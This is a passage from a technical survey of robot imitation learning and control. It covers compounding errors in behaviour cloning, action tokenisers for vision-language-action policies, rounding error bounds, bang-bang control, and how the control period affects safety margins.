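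Measurement error is usually a bigger problem. If the sensor is off by up to 2 mm, it may report the wrong side when the hand is near the dividing line. If the hand moves sideways at 0.5 m/s and the controller decides again every millisecond, the hand moves only 0.5 mm between decisions and can go back and forth in front of the pillar. Sontag calls this chattering and suggests holding each decision for a minimum time. In this example 8 ms is enough, because after moving 4 mm in one direction the hand has left the zone where the sensor can report the wrong side. The controller must therefore sample often enough to stay stable, but not so often that measurement errors reverse its decisions.

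A similar remedy is to give the controller memory, so that it stores the chosen side and changes it only when the measurements clearly favour the other. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) does this with overlapping regions to switch between heading for the goal and avoiding an obstacle. In its setting, a point moving among obstacles, this guarantees that the point avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal from every starting position. However, the robot may keep to an old choice for a while after it has become a bad one.

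The memory has to hold a discrete choice, because F is still continuous if the memory starts from the same value each time and changes continuously. F is also continuous if the policy depends continuously on a clock as well, although Sontag reports that such policies can stabilise many systems like the shopping cart.

Random noise can free a robot from a point where it would otherwise get stuck. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (Elamvazhuthi, 2026) gives a smooth rule that moves the robot towards the goal and adds noise proportional to its squared distance from the goal. The noise disappears at the goal, so the robot can settle there. In any connected, bounded region with smooth boundaries, the robot reaches the goal with probability one.

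This guarantee has no time limit, and a robot may stay in the pocket of a non-convex obstacle for a long time. The model also reflects the robot at the boundaries to keep it inside the region. On a real machine, the boundary would need a safety margin so that the robot doesn't hit the obstacle. If there is a deadline, noise doesn't remove the problem. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (2017) notes that noise only makes it impossible to predict which inputs will leave the device undecided.

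### When experts go both ways

The pillar argument applies even if the expert is perfectly consistent, but disagreement between experts can make the problem worse. If demonstrators choose a side at random whenever they start within 30 mm of the middle, a policy trained with squared error averages the two detours across that whole 60 mm range.

A common explanation for the success of diffusion and flow policies is that they avoid this average. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks by comparing flow policies with regression policies, which are trained with squared error, using the same network designs for both. The flow policies did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly those that demand high precision.

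They also looked for separate strategies in states where one would expect them. In Push-T, with the pusher on the block's axis of symmetry, all the sampled motions went to one side. They then replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which should cause many failures if the samples go both ways. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% in a simulated kitchen and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task.

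In another test, Pan and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with data from a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Flow's success rate fell from 78% to 72% and regression's rose from 58% to 64%. Disagreement between demonstrations may therefore explain part of the original gap, but flow still led by eight percentage points without it.

A policy may also avoid averaging by dropping one of the strategies. Always passing a pillar on the left, for example, is safe as long as the left side is open. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) found that ordinary diffusion policies sometimes lose demonstrated strategies, and changed the training to restore them. With the changed training, the robot used each hand equally often on two real tasks, but its success rate fell from 75% to 60% on one and from 100% to 90% on the other.

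Regression can fail by averaging expert actions, but this seems to be rare on common benchmarks. However, those benchmarks measure success rates and may contain few situations in which experts are evenly split.

### A small training error can grow exponentially

Simchowitz and colleagues examine a failure that needs neither an obstacle nor a disagreement. The policy copies the expert closely in every state that the expert visits, but once it runs on its own, its small errors grow. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

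- The dynamics are smooth, deterministic and unknown to the learner.
- The system is incrementally stable both without control and under the expert's control.
- The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the demonstrations contain no noise.
- The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each and can't practise or ask for more.
- The learned policy is "simple": it depends only on the present state, its average action is smooth, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state.

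The training error measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's in the expert's own states. The execution error is the extra cost when the policy controls the system. For a certain family of problems, a learner can reduce the training error to the order of

ε = n^(−s/k),

where k is the number of inputs of an unknown function and s ≥ 2 describes how smooth that function is. But whatever method the learner uses, there is a problem in the family where its execution error is at least of the order of

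min{ 1.05^H · ε, 1/(M·L²) }.

L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, and M limits how sharply its average action can curve. At 20 commands a second, 1.05^H is about 130 after five seconds and 17,000 after ten. With s = k = 2, ε falls as 1/n, so offsetting five seconds of growth takes about 130 times as many demonstrations. The result also covers offline reinforcement learning, where the policy is trained on recorded data and the cost function may be known.

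### Two systems that the demonstrations can't distinguish

The proof uses two systems with two state variables, p and q. For one choice of the constants, and with actions u and w, they are:

| | Next p | Next q |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.25p + 0.375q + u | −0.375p + 0.5q + w |
| System B | −0.9375p + 0.375q + u | 0.5q + w |

Both are stable if the controller does nothing. In system A, p would grow by itself, but q pushes it back.

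Every demonstration of this part of the task has p = 0. Both experts then choose u = −0.375q and w = 0, so the recordings from the two systems are identical. They don't show what the expert would do if p were not zero. Near the origin, a smooth policy that copies the demonstrations has to be roughly

u = a·p − 0.375q,

for some number a. The term −0.375q cancels the effect of q on p, which had kept system A stable. In one step, p is now multiplied by 1.25 + a in system A and by −0.9375 + a in system B. These two factors differ by 2.1875, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise gives 1.094 and −1.094. In at least one system, an error of 1 mm therefore grows to about 88 mm after 50 steps. Each expert uses the value of a that brings p to zero in its own system, but in the other system that value more than doubles the error at each step.

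Linear experts would be too easy to copy exactly, so Simchowitz and colleagues add a separate region where the expert's action follows a nonlinear function. The learner can estimate this function only to within about ε. The expert leaves the region with p = 0, but the learner leaves with a small error in p, which the next steps multiply. A learner could prevent this growth by not copying −0.375q, but it would then make a larger error in ordinary states, which is where the cap of 1/(M·L²) comes from.

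Stable dynamics are therefore not enough. The system must be stable *under the learned policy*. If it is, with constants C and ρ, and the policy has Lipschitz constant L, then the execution error is at most

C·(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the training error, measured with plain average distances. With C = 1, ρ = 0.5 and L = 1, the factor is 6, however long the horizon.

### The simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues trained several policies on 8,192 demonstrations from a four-dimensional version of system A, with constants that slow the growth. They ran each policy for up to 32 steps from 80 starting points and recorded the largest deviation in the direction of p, which the expert keeps at zero.

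The regression policy's deviation grew considerably with the horizon. During training, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its execution error rose, so a developer who tracked only held-out error would have thought the policy was improving. A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time did better. Predicting chunks of four or eight actions did better still and avoided exponential growth in deviation, because the system is stable while a chunk runs without feedback.

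Random actions beat all the learned policies. The random actions produced larger errors at first, but the stable system damped those errors. The simulation confirms that ordinary training can produce the failure. It doesn't show how often the failure occurs, because Simchowitz and colleagues built the system to provoke it.

### Why imitation with discrete actions is different

If an expert chooses from a finite set of actions, a learner can match most of its choices exactly. Suppose the learner errs with probability 0.0001 per step on the expert's states, over 100 steps. The chance of any error is then at most 1%. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, a run with an error has a total penalty at most 100 higher than the expert's, so the expected extra penalty is at most 1. This bound grows with the square of the number of steps, not exponentially. With a suitable training objective, it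 may not depend on the number of steps at all.

This argument depends on the number of wrong actions, regardless of the size of each error, so a continuous command that is off by a millionth of a millimetre counts as wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner can estimate a function with Lipschitz constant 1 to within about 1/n from n exact samples, yet still be wrong at practically every new point. The better result for discrete actions therefore doesn't apply to continuous ones. Rounding the actions makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can then compound.

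### What removes the exponential growth

The proof works because the demonstrations never show what to do when p is not zero. One recording with p = 1 mm would show whether the expert responds with u = −1.25 mm or 0.94 mm. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning works if the expert's states are spread out enough, for example because someone adds noise during the demonstrations. If the system is stable under the expert and both policies are smooth, the execution error is at most the training error times a factor proportional to the horizon, plus a term for states at the edge of the data.

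Knowing the dynamics also helps, because the learner can then limit its search to policies that keep the system stable. Finding those policies may take a lot of computation, however.

The third remedy is a policy that isn't simple in the sense of the theorem. Suppose the deviation follows

x(t+1) = ±1.1·x(t) + u(t),

where the sign is fixed but unknown. A correction of −1.1x cancels the deviation if the sign is positive, and 1.1x cancels it if the sign is negative. With an initial deviation of 1 mm, different policies give:

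| Policy | Deviation |
|---|---|
| Best smooth policy, u = k·x | 117 mm after 50 steps |
| Alternate between the two corrections | at most 2.2 mm, then zero |
| Choose a correction at random at each step | zero with probability ½ after each step, but above 50 mm in 3% of runs |
| Do nothing for one step, observe the sign, then correct | at most 1.1 mm, then zero |

A non-smooth policy that switches corrections according to the size of x also works. Switching, memory and randomness are much the same methods that help a robot past a pillar. The random policy is the least attractive for safety because it usually removes the error at once but occasionally makes it very large. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that a broad class of random policies can't fully avoid the problem, since in the worst case their execution error either grows exponentially or falls more slowly than the training error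 as demonstrations are added.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats the lower bound as evidence that a different learning procedure won't be enough, so it examines changes to how policies act and to the data they learn from.

### Unstable dynamics

A separate theorem shows that when a system is unstable without control but stable under the expert, the execution error can reach the order of 2^H·ε, up to a constant limit. This holds for every method that learns only from the recordings, even if its policy is random or discontinuous, or has memory.

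The theorem covers long horizons only when the state has many dimensions. With d dimensions, it covers up to ½·e^(d/8) steps. A seven-joint arm has 14 dimensions, which gives only two steps. A humanoid with 30 joints could plausibly have 60, which gives about 900. This limit comes from the proof, so it doesn't show that longer horizons are safe in fewer dimensions.

The theorem doesn't apply when the learner can interact with the system. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes one such method, DAgger, in which the learned policy runs first and an expert then supplies the correct actions for the states it reached. The learner adds these to its data and trains again. Reinforcement learning also involves interaction, so the theorem doesn't cover humanoids that learn to balance by trial and error in simulation.

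### How far the worst cases apply to real robots

A lower bound of this kind means that no simple method works on every problem in the family, but a typical robot differs from those problems in several ways. Engineers know an arm's equations reasonably well, and its servos damp many disturbances. Human demonstrators wobble and correct themselves, so their data covers a wider range of states. Most recent policies also output actions in chunks of several steps rather than one at a time.

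In Pan and colleagues' benchmarks, regression policies usually matched flow policies, which suggests the same conclusion. The benchmarks don't test the theorem directly, because the regression policies also used action chunks, and chunking alone is enough to escape the theorem's construction. The remaining gaps on precise insertion tasks are consistent with small errors mattering more there, but Pan and colleagues attribute flow's advantage to computing actions in several trained steps.

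The mechanism is still relevant to a real arm. The demonstrations may never show the hand 5 mm to one side of its usual path, in which case a low training error is not evidence of how the policy will behave there. A developer can test this by pushing the hand a few millimetres off its path during a slow, supervised run and measuring whether the deviation shrinks or grows over the next steps.

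## Rounding actions into tokens

Robot policies built on language models often choose each action from a finite set. As Simchowitz and colleagues noted, rounding makes exact imitation possible again, but the rounding error can compound. Its size depends on the tokeniser, the procedure that turns continuous actions into action tokens and back. The policy can also choose the wrong token, which can cause a much larger error than rounding does.

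### Why language models use action tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every symbol in a finite vocabulary, picks one, adds it to its input and repeats. If some of the symbols stand for movements, one network can read an instruction, process a camera image and produce a motion. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *M²Tok* that developers can then keep the training methods and software they already use for text. A flow-matching head needs an extra network component and a different training objective.

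Training on demonstrations reduces the sum

−Σ log p(c_i | c_1, …, c_(i−1), o),

where o is the observation and c_i is the i-th token of the recorded motion.

Tokens also let a policy represent the left and right detours around a box separately. It can give the token for each detour a probability of nearly 0.5 and almost nothing to the tokens that lead into the box. Its choice jumps from one detour token to the other, so the pillar argument against continuous policies doesn't apply.

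### Uniform bins

The simplest tokeniser divides the range of each number into equal bins. If the hand's sideways target has a range of 100 mm and there are 256 bins, each bin is 100/256 = 0.39 mm wide. The tokeniser replaces the target with the middle of its bin, so the error is at most half a bin, or about 0.2 mm. With the same maximum error in all three directions, the target is off by at most 0.34 mm.

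The same number of bins can be much coarser for a joint angle. A shoulder joint with a range of 3 radians has bins 0.0117 radians wide, and an error of half a bin moves the hand of a 0.8 m arm by 4.7 mm. That is nearly all of the 5 mm margin in the earlier example.

A policy can use a smaller range by outputting changes in position instead of positions, but then the errors may add up, as in the earlier scalar example. If nothing damps or amplifies them, errors of 0.2 mm per step in the same direction add up to 20 mm after 100 steps. But rounding errors usually vary in sign. If they are independent and spread evenly over the bin, the typical deviation after 100 steps is about 1.1 mm.

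The training loss doesn't depend on the order of the bins. If the recorded target is in bin 128 and the policy gives that bin a probability of 0.6, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.4 is on bin 129, 0.4 mm away, or on bin 250, 48 mm away.

*Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a baseline tokeniser whose 256 bins covered the 1st to the 99th percentile of the recorded values for each number in a command. If a tokeniser puts every value beyond such a range into the outermost bin, the rounding error for those values can exceed half a bin. The tokeniser would then weaken those commands, which could include an emergency swerve.

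Bins also produce long sequences. A chunk of eight commands with seven numbers each takes 56 tokens, which the policy generates one after another. Only two of the 179,622 different sequences in the training data shared their first eight tokens, so those tokens nearly always determined the other 48. Chen and colleagues therefore had a policy predict only eight tokens and looked up the rest in the training data. Success fell from 67.7% to 51.0% when the robot executed four of the eight commands before looking again, and from 68.6% to 28.1% when it executed all eight. The predicted tokens matched the beginning of a training sequence in only 10 of 116,977 cases, so the lookup almost always used the nearest sequence instead.

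### Compressing a motion into frequencies

FAST, a tokeniser that several vision-language-action models use, describes a motion as a sum of waves. For each of the seven numbers, it takes the H commands u_0 to u_(H−1) and computes their discrete cosine transform. In its standard form, this is

X_k = s_k · Σ u_n · cos(πk(n + ½)/H),

with the sum running over n. The factor s_k is √(1/H) for k = 0 and √(2/H) otherwise, which makes the transform preserve distances. X_0 describes the average of the commands, X_1 a slow change from the beginning to the end, and the later coefficients describe faster and faster oscillations. FAST then rounds the coefficients.

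Suppose eight commands place the hand 0, 1, 2, …, 7 mm from its starting point. The coefficients are 9.90, −6.44, 0, −0.67, 0, −0.20, 0 and −0.05. Rounding them to whole numbers gives 10, −6, 0, −1 and four zeros. The motion decoded from these numbers is within 0.36 mm of the original at every command.

The last step, byte-pair encoding, gives frequent combinations of numbers, such as runs of zeros, their own tokens. This step loses no information, so all the error comes from rounding the coefficients. The transform preserves distances, which limits this error. With eight commands, no command can be off by more than 1.4 times the spacing of the rounded coefficients.

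A wrongly predicted coefficient changes the whole motion. If the policy outputs 6 instead of −6 in this example, the decoded motion starts at about 6 mm and runs backwards to about 1 mm. Tokens also vary in how many coefficients they represent, so one wrong token can shift all the later coefficients out of position.

### Learned codebooks

Other tokenisers learn their vocabulary from recorded motions. An encoder network compresses a motion into one or more lists of numbers. The tokeniser replaces each list with the nearest entry in a codebook, and the index of that entry is the token. A decoder network turns the entries back into a motion. Xu and colleagues train these parts with three losses. One reduces the difference between the original and the decoded motion, another moves the codebook entries towards the encoder's outputs, and the third keeps the encoder's outputs close to the entries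 that replace them.

With eight tokens and 128 possible values for each, such a tokeniser can represent 128^8, or about 7 × 10^16, different motions. It uses 56 bits for a chunk of 56 numbers, or one bit per number on average, whereas rounding each number to one of 256 bins uses eight bits per number. It can still be accurate because the motions robots make are a small fraction of all possible combinations of numbers.

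Xu and colleagues measured an average error of 0.0055 for FAST on recordings of simulated two-armed robots, compared with 0.0044 and 0.0032 for two learned tokenisers and 0.0024 for their own. Their tokeniser splits each list into parts, each with its own codebook. A single codebook of 1,024 entries allows 1,024 possible values for a list, while the same number of entries divided into four codebooks of 256 allows 256^4, or about 4 billion.

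Uniform bins limit the error for every command within their range. A learned codebook can have a small average error but large errors on motions that are rare in the recordings.

### How rounding error grows with the horizon

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, derive bounds for policies that learn from rounded actions. The expert gives n demonstrations of H steps each, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average rounding error in the demonstrations and Π the set of policies that the learner can choose from, which must include the expert with rounded actions. If the expert's choices are partly random, then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the learner's total expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

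H·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H²·ε.

Quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves the first term, which comes from sampling, but doesn't change the second, which comes from rounding.

The bound has two main conditions. The system must be incrementally stable under the expert, in the strong sense used by Simchowitz and colleagues. Since the dynamics may be random, Cao and Xie compare two runs with the same random disturbances. The policies must also be smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that the total variation distance between a policy's action distributions at two states is at most proportional to the distance between the states. If the factor is 0.01 per millimetre, a shift of 1 mm changes the probability of any set of tokens by at most 0.01. An ordinary Lipschitz condition isn't enough to rule out the exponential growth described earlier.

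The square of H comes from combining these conditions. Stability keeps the shift in the state caused by rounding within a fixed multiple of ε. Smoothness then limits the chance that this shift changes the policy's choice at any one step to an amount proportional to ε. Over H steps, the chance of at least one changed choice is at most of order Hε, and a run in which this happens can lose up to H.

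A deterministic policy can't satisfy the smoothness condition unless its action stays constant over whole regions, because any change in action, however small, counts as a completely different choice. Cao and Xie therefore use a relaxed condition that ignores differences of up to a few times ε. Uniform bins satisfy it for a Lipschitz expert, because rounding adds at most 2ε to the distance between two actions. If the expert also reacts weakly enough to changes in the state, the H² term disappears. For example, if action errors of size ε shift the state by at most c·ε, the expert's Lipschitz constant must be below 1/c.

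No method that learns only from rounded demonstrations can avoid the rounding error entirely. For a deterministic expert, Cao and Xie prove that there is always a problem on which the expected loss is at least of order

H·(1/n + ε).

For a random expert, 1/√n replaces 1/n, and a loss of that size occurs with probability at least one in eight. Both results assume the learner builds its policy for each step without using data from later steps. The two errors add up, so a loss of order Hε remains even with unlimited data, and the sampling error remains even with perfect resolution.

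With the same 256 bins, and actions measured as a fraction of the 10 cm range, ε is at most 0.002. Over 100 steps, ignoring constant factors, the rounding term H²·ε is 20 and H·ε is 0.2, where the largest possible loss is 100. Like the bound for grids, these bounds limit only the expected loss, and an expected loss of 0.2 could mean that one run in 500 has the maximum loss.

### A tokeniser that keeps the hand moving

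A tokeniser with a small average error can violate the smoothness condition. Cao and Xie show what can then happen, using a system whose state is a single number:

x(t+1) = 0.2·x(t) + 0.3·u(t).

The expert chooses u = arctan(x), which at least halves the distance to zero at every step. The reward is 1 minus the difference between the chosen action and arctan(x). The tokeniser decodes almost every action correctly but is wrong in three very narrow ranges of x. For one choice of constants, a run that starts at zero continues like this:

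| State | Expert's action | Decoded action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.0012 |
| 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 1 | 0.3002 |
| 0.3002 | 0.2917 | −0.1946 | 0.0017 |
| 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 1 | 0.3003 |

From then on, the state alternates between about 0.002 and 0.3, and the policy loses an average of 0.74 per step. If one unit is 100 mm, the hand jumps back and forth by 30 mm instead of coming to rest.

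The problem is hard to see in the recordings. When the expert is in control, x passes through the range that the tokeniser decodes as 1 at most twice on its way to zero, so the average rounding error over 1,000 steps is about 0.005. A very small random disturbance occasionally pushes the state out of the loop, but the state soon returns. The loss per step is then of order 1/|log ε|, which is still far larger than ε.

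Uniform bins can't cause this loop because they have no range with a large error. If every decoded action is within 0.001 of the expert's, the state settles within 0.0006 of zero. Cao and Xie designed their tokeniser to fail and don't show that ordinary training would produce one like it. Their example is a reason to test a learned tokeniser on motions that are rare in the recordings.

### What 22 tokenisers had in common

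Chen and colleagues combined five kinds of codebook with three kinds of network to make 22 learned tokenisers, and trained the same type of policy with each. They measured each tokeniser's reconstruction error, which is the average difference between a recorded motion and its decoded version. In simulated manipulation tasks, a large error always led to poor results, but tokenisers with similarly small errors led to very different success rates. For three of the five codebook types, more accurate tokenisers tended to do worse, with rank correlations between error and success of 0.35 to 0.50.

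The robot's tolerance for error depended on the task. When Chen and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.07 to the commands of a flow-matching policy, success stayed close to its original level on three tasks. With noise of up to 0.30, success fell to 17.3%, 64.3% and 2.7%. Reconstruction error therefore has to be small enough for the task, but reducing it further doesn't predict higher success.

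In one study, researchers separated the effect of rounding from that of token prediction by passing a flow-matching policy's motions through a tokeniser and back, then having a simulated robot execute the result. This introduces rounding error without requiring a policy to predict tokens. They tested 63 tokeniser configurations this way and also with a policy that predicted tokens. Nearly all the configurations did better without prediction, and their success rates were similarly high. Success varied widely with prediction, so most of the variation must have come from predicting tokens.

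At least 96.2% of predicted token sequences differed in some way from the recorded ones, excluding two tokenisers that had collapsed to almost a single output. Many of these differences were harmless, since several token sequences can decode to good motions. When Chen and colleagues restricted the policy to sequences from the training data, average success fell by 15 to 20 percentage points.

They write the expected error of one chunk as

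E = E_match + (1 − p)·M,

where p is the probability that the policy predicts the recorded sequence, E_match is the contribution from those cases, and M is the average error when the prediction differs. Training the tokeniser reduces E_match and training the policy increases p, but neither directly limits M. If a predicted sequence doesn't correspond to any recorded motion, the decoder has never learned what to do with it and can produce a large movement.

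Their remedy is to train the decoder on deliberately altered tokens, so that a slightly wrong token still produces nearly the right motion. They also train the encoder to make tokens that are easier to predict. On average, this raised success in simulation by 10.4 or 11.3 points, depending on how many commands the robot executed at a time. When a real arm stacked blocks and hung up cups using five of the tokenisers, its successes rose from 56 to 166 out of 300 attempts. The change to the encoder made reconstruction 7.2% less accurate on average, which is further evidence that accuracy isn't the main limit.

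Chen and colleagues trained each tokeniser once and, in the main comparison, trained only one policy with each. When they repeated the policy training ten times for two tokenisers, the standard deviation of the success rate was between 1.2 and 5.8 points, depending on the task. Small differences between individual tokenisers are therefore weak evidence that one is better. Chen and colleagues also warn that higher success rates do not guarantee safety.

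Xu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, attributing the higher success of their policies to more accurate reconstruction. However, they also changed how the language model receives the tokens it has already produced, so the gain may not come from accuracy alone. Both results could also hold if the older tokenisers were not accurate enough for the tasks.

### Better vision, coarser actions

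If tokens can carry only a limited amount of information, a policy might be unable to use everything its cameras show. Shiba (2026), in *The Compression Gap*, tested this by replacing a small vision network, ResNet-18, with SigLIP, a larger one pretrained on images and text from the web. One group of policies produced continuous actions by diffusion. The other used eight tokens with 1,000 possible values each. The table gives their success rates on ten simulated tasks:

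| Actions | Policy size | ResNet-18 | SigLIP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Medium | 36.4% | 57.6% | 21.2 points |
| Continuous | Large | 44.0% | 70.0% | 26.0 points |
| Tokens | Medium | 53.8% | 57.4% | 3.6 points |
| Tokens | Large | 48.0% | 58.4% | 10.4 points |

Shiba attributes the difference to the tokens' capacity. Eight tokens with 1,000 possible values each can carry at most 8·log₂(1,000), or about 80, bits per chunk. If the tokens are already full, a better vision network can't improve the actions.

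A larger codebook should then preserve more of the gain from a better vision network. The gain was 3.6 points with 1,000 values per token, 15.2 with 1,920, and 4.0 with 4,375. The gain was larger at 1,920 than at 1,000 mainly because success with the weaker vision network fell from 53.8% to 42.6%, while success with SigLIP hardly changed, at 57.4% and 57.8%. The experiment therefore shows a difference between two types of policy but doesn't establish that token capacity caused it.

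The experiment also used only one benchmark and trained each policy once. Shiba tested each policy every 50 training rounds and reported its best result, which tends to overstate performance. Each test had 500 runs, so the standard error is about 2 points for a success rate near 50% and about 3 points for the difference between two such rates. A gain of 3.6 points could therefore be due to chance. The gains of 21 and 26 points are much larger than this error, but repeated training could still change them. The experiment measured only success, not collisions.

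### Rounding error and the wrong token

Choosing the wrong token is more likely to cause a dangerous motion than rounding is. With 256 bins over 10 cm, rounding moves a target by at most 0.2 mm, but a wrong token can move it by almost 10 cm. At 20 commands a second, covering that distance before the next command would take an average speed of 2 m/s. If the robot is touching an object and its servo pushes with one newton per millimetre of error, rounding adds up to 0.2 N, whereas a target 48 mm too far adds 48 N.

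With fine bins and a stable arm, the rounding error is usually small compared with a margin of several millimetres. Rounding can still be dangerous when the system amplifies deviations, when the bins cover a wide range, or when a learned tokeniser has a large error in an unusual situation.

Even rare prediction errors matter when a policy generates many tokens. Suppose the policy samples each token from its predicted probabilities, and one in 1,000 is badly wrong. A chunk of 56 tokens then contains at least one such token 5.4% of the time. With eight commands per chunk at 20 commands a second, that is about one bad chunk every seven seconds. Always choosing the most probable token avoids these rare draws, but it doesn't help if that token is wrong.

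An early mistake can also affect later tokens, because the policy builds on its own output without revising it. *DFM-VLA* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy revise the whole sequence several times before the robot moves. It also rounds each number to one of 2,001 evenly spaced values and trains the network to represent neighbouring values similarly, so the policy can use their order. On a simulated benchmark with five tasks in a row, the robot completed an average of 4.58 tasks with this tokeniser and 4.44 without it. The benchmark doesn't show whether large errors became rarer.

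Continuous policies can also make large prediction errors. For example, a flow-matching policy can choose the blocked side of a box. Limiting the change between successive commands catches some of these errors in both continuous and tokenised policies. A limit of 25 mm per command would stop a sudden 100 mm jump, but not a steady movement in the wrong direction.

### Only two commands per joint

The most extreme rounding, called bang-bang control, leaves each joint with two commands, full force in one direction or the other. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train policies that could choose only between these extremes. These policies matched the best continuous ones on several simulated control benchmarks. Continuous policies also often learned to choose commands at the limits of their range.

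In *Solving Continuous Control via Q-Learning* (2023), Seyde and colleagues matched leading continuous methods with a similarly coarse set of actions. Their network estimates a value for each command of each joint separately, then combines the estimates. For seven joints with two commands each, the network needs 14 estimates instead of one for each of the 128 combinations. With ten commands per joint, it needs 70 instead of 10 million.

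Full force is often the fastest way to move, which helps explain these results. Suppose the hand must move 0.4 m, starting and ending at rest, and can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². Accelerating fully for half the distance and then braking fully takes 0.89 seconds, the shortest possible time. A smoother motion, in which the acceleration falls steadily from 2 to −2 m/s², takes 1.10 seconds. A benchmark that rewards speed and does not penalise force favours the first motion.

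On a real robot, the extra force heats the motors more, since the heat in a motor's windings grows roughly with the square of its torque. The smooth motion takes only 22% longer, but its squared acceleration, added up over the movement, is 59% lower. Sudden reversals also load the gears and can make the arm vibrate. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues note that energy and maintenance costs affect the choice of controller on real hardware, unlike in the benchmarks.

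The difference is clearest when the hand should stay still. A controller that chooses between only two commands 20 times a second has to alternate between full acceleration in opposite directions. The hand then moves only about 0.6 mm to either side, so the measured position error would be small, but the motors reverse at full force 72,000 times an hour. Adding a third command for zero force would let the hand rest, and more bins would let it brake gently. A penalty for effort or for changes in command favours policies that use these extra commands.

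## Time steps and actions executed without feedback

The hand in the last example kept moving because its controller could change the command only 20 times a second. Every digital controller has such a limit, whatever values its commands can take. The time between one command and the next is the control period, T. Most controllers use a zero-order hold, which means that a command stays constant until the next one arrives:

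u(t) = u(k) for kT ≤ t < (k+1)T.

If the policy sends a target position, the target stays constant for the whole period while the servo keeps correcting towards it. If the policy sends a torque or an acceleration, the robot receives that same torque or acceleration for the whole period.

### Safe at every sample, unsafe in between

*On Sampling Time and Invariance* (Schutz, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) examined how the control period affects the set of states from which a controller can stay safe. Its example amounts to a cart on a straight track that must stay within 10 m of the centre, with a speed of at most 10 m/s and an acceleration of at most 10 m/s². The set for a period of 1.5 seconds contained the whole set for 0.5 seconds and some further states, although one would expect a controller that reacts more often to keep the cart safe from more states.

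One of those further states is a cart 9 m from the centre, moving outwards at 6 m/s. With a period of 1.5 seconds, the controller can brake at a constant 8 m/s². At the next sample the cart is at 9 m again, now moving inwards at 6 m/s, and another command brings it to rest at 4.5 m. All the sampled positions are within the limit, but the cart reached 11.25 m after 0.75 seconds. With a period of 0.5 seconds, even full braking leaves the cart outside the limit at the next sample, at 10.75 m, so the program correctly rejects this state.

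The equations for the longer period predict the sampled states exactly, so a more accurate numerical method would not help. The mistake is checking the constraint only at the samples. For the same reason, the PDDL+ planner with a two-second time step accepted a plan in which the hand hit the box and came back.

### How much clearance a period requires

Keeping a minimum clearance prevents this. If the hand never moves faster than v during a period of length T, it travels at most v·T before the next sample. A hand that starts the period at a distance D from a stationary obstacle therefore stays at least D − v·T away. If D is greater than v·T, it can't touch the obstacle during that period.

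A robot moving at 1.5 m/s and receiving ten commands a second needs 15 cm of clearance. If it executes a one-second action chunk before its next observation, it needs 1.5 m. The cart fails the test because it had 1 m of clearance and could cover 9 m in one period at its initial speed.

If the obstacle can approach at speed w, the required clearance is (v + w)·T. The robot must also be able to stop after the next sample, and braking from 1.5 m/s at 3 m/s² takes another 37.5 cm. If the command is an acceleration, v must be the highest speed the robot can reach within the period.

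The robot needs less clearance than v·T from known obstacles. A planner can check the whole path of a chunk against a wall, and the hand can then pass 5 cm from the wall if it follows that path to within 5 cm. The robot needs the full 1.5 m from anything it has not detected or can't predict. Long chunks therefore require little extra clearance in a closed cell full of fixed equipment, but a great deal in a corridor where someone may come round the corner.

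### States from which a held command is safe

The margin v·T also ignores the direction of movement. Schutz and colleagues give a more exact condition, which they call M-step hold control invariance. The controller may change its command only every M short steps, but the state must satisfy the constraints at every short step. To find the largest set with this property, a program starts with all permitted states. It removes every state from which no constant command keeps the next M states inside the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

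The cart's 1.5-second period consists of three short steps of 0.5 seconds. The program now removes the state at 9 m and 6 m/s, because every permitted command takes the cart past 10 m at the first short step.

Schutz and colleagues prove that, if the program finishes, the set for M + 1 steps lies inside the set for M steps. The controller can therefore switch to a shorter hold at any time while the robot is running, because every state that is safe for the longer hold is also safe for the shorter one. Before it switches to a longer hold, it must bring the robot into the smaller set for that hold.

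The system could still violate the constraint between two short steps, and the model may be wrong. A robust version of the method therefore adds an error bound that grows with the time since the last measurement and resets at the next one. In one example, the state must stay between −1 and 1, and the program uses a linear model of a nonlinear system. The bound on the model error is 0.018 after 0.1 seconds, 0.11 after 0.5 seconds and 0.29 after 1 second. As long as the real system stays within the assumed bound, including between samples, a suitable controller can satisfy the constraints at every instant. The guarantee assumes perfect measurements, and the set may be empty if the error bound is wide. Schutz and colleagues leave the design of controllers that change their own period to future work.

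### Why shorter steps make learning harder

Many training methods get worse as the time step shrinks. The shortest step that the hardware allows can therefore be a poor choice for a learned controller, despite the advantages of short steps described so far.

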